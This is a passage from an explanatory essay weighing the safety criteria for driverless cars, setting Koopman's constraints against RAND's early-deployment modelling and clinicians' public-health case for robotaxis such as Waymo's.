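The last constraint is how much people travel and how they do it. Cars that are 20 per cent safer per mile prevent no deaths if they lead people to drive 25 per cent more. Robotaxis could also draw passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, and leave public transport short of money. The extra driving matters less as the cars get safer. If they cut deaths per mile by 80 per cent, driving would have to increase fivefold to cancel the benefit.

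A reader of Koopman's essay objected that some of the extra trips would be worth the risk, for example because people could go to places they could not reach before. The reader pointed out that society could save lives by enforcing a 40 mph limit on interstate highways, but few people would want it to. A developer also can't test a car for this constraint, since the result depends on fares, bus services and the number of competitors. A city or state could manage it better.

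### A fleet of 18-year-olds

Regulators usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts". US rules are more specific. Under them, whether a risk is unreasonable depends on how useful the product is, how many people it exposes to the danger, how likely and severe the harm is, and whether a better design is feasible.

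In practice, NHTSA applies the idea to particular faults. It can order a recall when an airbag fails to inflate or a robotaxi drives into floodwater. If a model's owners crash more often than other people for no identifiable reason, NHTSA does not normally recall the model, and Koopman and Widen say the agency has not historically considered net risk.

Koopman illustrates the resulting gap with an imaginary city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars rely too much on fast reactions and miss subtle signs of danger. One crashes on a wet bend, another misjudges a gap, and a third fails to slow down near a playground. Engineers find no common defect to repair, so there is no basis for a recall.

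The city could still become much more dangerous. Suppose that young drivers drive 5 per cent of its miles and crash three times as often as everyone else. If the whole fleet drove like them, the city would have 2.7 times as many crashes, although no car would drive worse than people the state already licenses. Society puts up with young drivers because they are few and soon improve. According to Koopman's slides for a 2024 talk, *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times better than a 16-year-old. Software might not mature in the same way, and recalls would put little pressure on the company to improve it.

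The two criteria can also conflict in the other direction. Waymo's cars have a good balance of risk on injuries, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But the company has had to recall them over specific risks that NHTSA would not accept, involving school buses, floods and roadworks.

A developer can close part of the gap by defining "unreasonable" more broadly than regulators do. Waymo, for example, includes a comparison with human crash rates among its release criteria. A fleet that crashed as often as 18-year-old drivers should fail that comparison if Waymo's undisclosed target is strict enough.

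### The case for early deployment

The opposing argument is that people will die in crashes while the country waits for safer automated cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled what would happen if the United States allowed automated cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, or only once they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of their 500 scenarios.

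| | Allow cars that are slightly safer | Wait for nearly perfect cars |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10% better than human drivers | About 90% better |
| When the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| When they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early policy saves 520,000 more lives in this comparison. It saves more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

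The model's results are not forecasts, because it calculates deaths from assumptions that users have to supply. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that these assumptions include how fast people adopt the cars, how quickly the cars improve, whether older cars can receive the improvements, and how much more people drive.

By 2040 the cars in the two scenarios are about equally safe. The early policy does better mainly because people have been buying the cars for 20 years, so many more of them are on the road. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the cars improve because they are widely used. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might lead to few extra deaths if the cars could become much safer without wide use, but thought this implausible.

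Waymo's record is evidence against that assumption. The company reported 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles, a distance its present fleet covers in little more than a week. A developer can apparently become much safer than human drivers on injuries before it has a large fleet, so it has less reason to release a car that is only 10 per cent better. But the record also strengthens the case for expanding Waymo's service now. Its 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes is within the range of RAND's stricter policies, at least in the cities it serves, and every further year of waiting allows injuries that expansion could prevent.

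The 10 per cent rule would also be hard to apply because, as Kalra acknowledged, there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. By a calculation that Kalra and Paddock published in 2016, a tester would need 11 billion miles to prove even a 20 per cent reduction in deaths. A regulator who approved cars for being 10 per cent safer would therefore be relying on an estimate, and some of the cars might be worse than human drivers. If so, people on the road today would bear extra risk so that others could be safer later, which Koopman and Widen regard as another form of risk transfer.

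Kalra also did not think the numbers were enough to decide the policy. She told RAND that a backlash against one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to the most deaths of all, so the best time to launch was probably somewhere between slightly safer and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded the autonomous vehicle company Nuro and stated that this had no influence on the work.

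#### Driverless cars as public health

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who treats crash victims, has made the most prominent recent case for deploying driverless cars quickly. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on Schneier on Security, quotes him comparing Waymo's results to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is working so well that continuing to give anyone a placebo would be unethical. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the technology could eliminate car crashes as a leading cause of death in the United States.

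In his July 2026 essay, Slotkin argues that people hold machines to a standard they never apply to themselves. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions because they sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer, and local news showed the pictures. Waymo later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without a crash. About 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, and those deaths rarely make headlines. Slotkin says the standards differ partly because nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare the robotaxi with an unrealistically good driver.

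In May 2026 Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised an open letter, which 18 other clinicians signed at first. It urged governments to replace unjustified barriers with rules based on evidence, and criticised efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts and elsewhere. The letter relied on a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own employees, covering 56.7 million miles, as Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reported. Slotkin says neither organiser is paid for this work or has a financial interest in any driverless car company. The letter also called for compulsory, standardised safety data from every company, which Koopman has wanted for years.

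The comparison with a medical trial works best for the cars Waymo runs now, in the places where it runs them. A drug stays the same after its trial, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software. A successful trial of one company's drug would also not justify prescribing another company's drug.

#### Injuries and everyday bad driving

Koopman's thought experiment and RAND's published totals count only deaths, so they leave out most of the people whom human drivers hurt. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) cites NHTSA's estimate that distracted driving killed 3,208 Americans in 2024 and injured 315,167, about 98 injuries for every death. A fleet that prevented 30,000 deaths a year would presumably also prevent a very large number of injuries, and anyone weighing the 10,000 children fairly would have to count those injuries too. This objection applies more to Koopman's example than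 to his criterion, because his definition of positive risk balance covers several kinds of harm. RAND's model can also include injuries.

The comparison is similarly unbalanced for bad driving that hurts nobody. Koopman counts it against robotaxis when they block a fire engine or pass a stopped school bus. Human drivers do both, as he and Widen acknowledge, but nobody records how often per mile. Without that figure, people in effect compare the robotaxi with a human who never does either.

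Crash statistics can favour robotaxis in the same way. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses the risk that the cars impose on others when they stop in traffic or brake for no reason. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death will not appear in crash statistics.

### What would the constraints cost?

Koopman writes that violating even one constraint makes a design unacceptable, however well it does on the others. Taken literally, that rule could keep a life-saving car off the road. Eight modest requirements can also be hard to meet together. A car with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest, would have only a 43 per cent chance of meeting them all.

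It is fairly easy to estimate how many more injury crashes there would be if Waymo stopped its service. About half the fleet's 6 million miles a week are driven without passengers, at least in California. If passengers drove themselves instead, and crashed as often as Waymo's human benchmark, there would be about 7 more injury crashes a week. If human taxi drivers covered all 6 million miles, there would be about 19 more.

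Koopman answers that he is asking for cars that are good enough, not perfect. He bases most of the thresholds on what a reasonable or competent human driver would do, and says that once a car has met them all, nobody should hold it back in the hope of something better. He would accept a car whose average risk was no higher than that of comparable human drivers. He concedes in a footnote that the first fleets to win acceptance might save "not-quite-as-many lives" as they could have without the other constraints.

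Some safety campaigners ask for much more. In *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Conner (2026) presents a rule from Families for Safe Streets that would require the cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any operational design domain. According to Waymo, its cars are about 19 times safer for serious-injury crashes but only 5.6 times safer for all injury crashes. If a regulator applied the rule to all injury crashes, it would ban a service that prevents four-fifths of them. This is a much clearer example of a threshold leading to more deaths than anything on Koopman's list.

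Koopman could reply, as Kalra did, that ignoring the other constraints would provoke a backlash and lead to more deaths in the end. The evidence for this is mixed. Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, but the industry continued, and Waymo has since grown greatly.

The freeway incidents of 2026 suggest that authorities can often enforce a constraint without giving up most of the benefit. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, California barred them from freeways but let them keep carrying passengers on city streets, where the evidence of their safety is strongest. Some faults would be harder to isolate. If the cars had trouble detecting children, for example, almost any street might be dangerous, and the regulator would have to choose between protecting the children and protecting the larger number of people the service was keeping safe. Under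 Koopman's constraints, that fleet would be unacceptable, but he does not say how quickly it should leave the road or who should decide.
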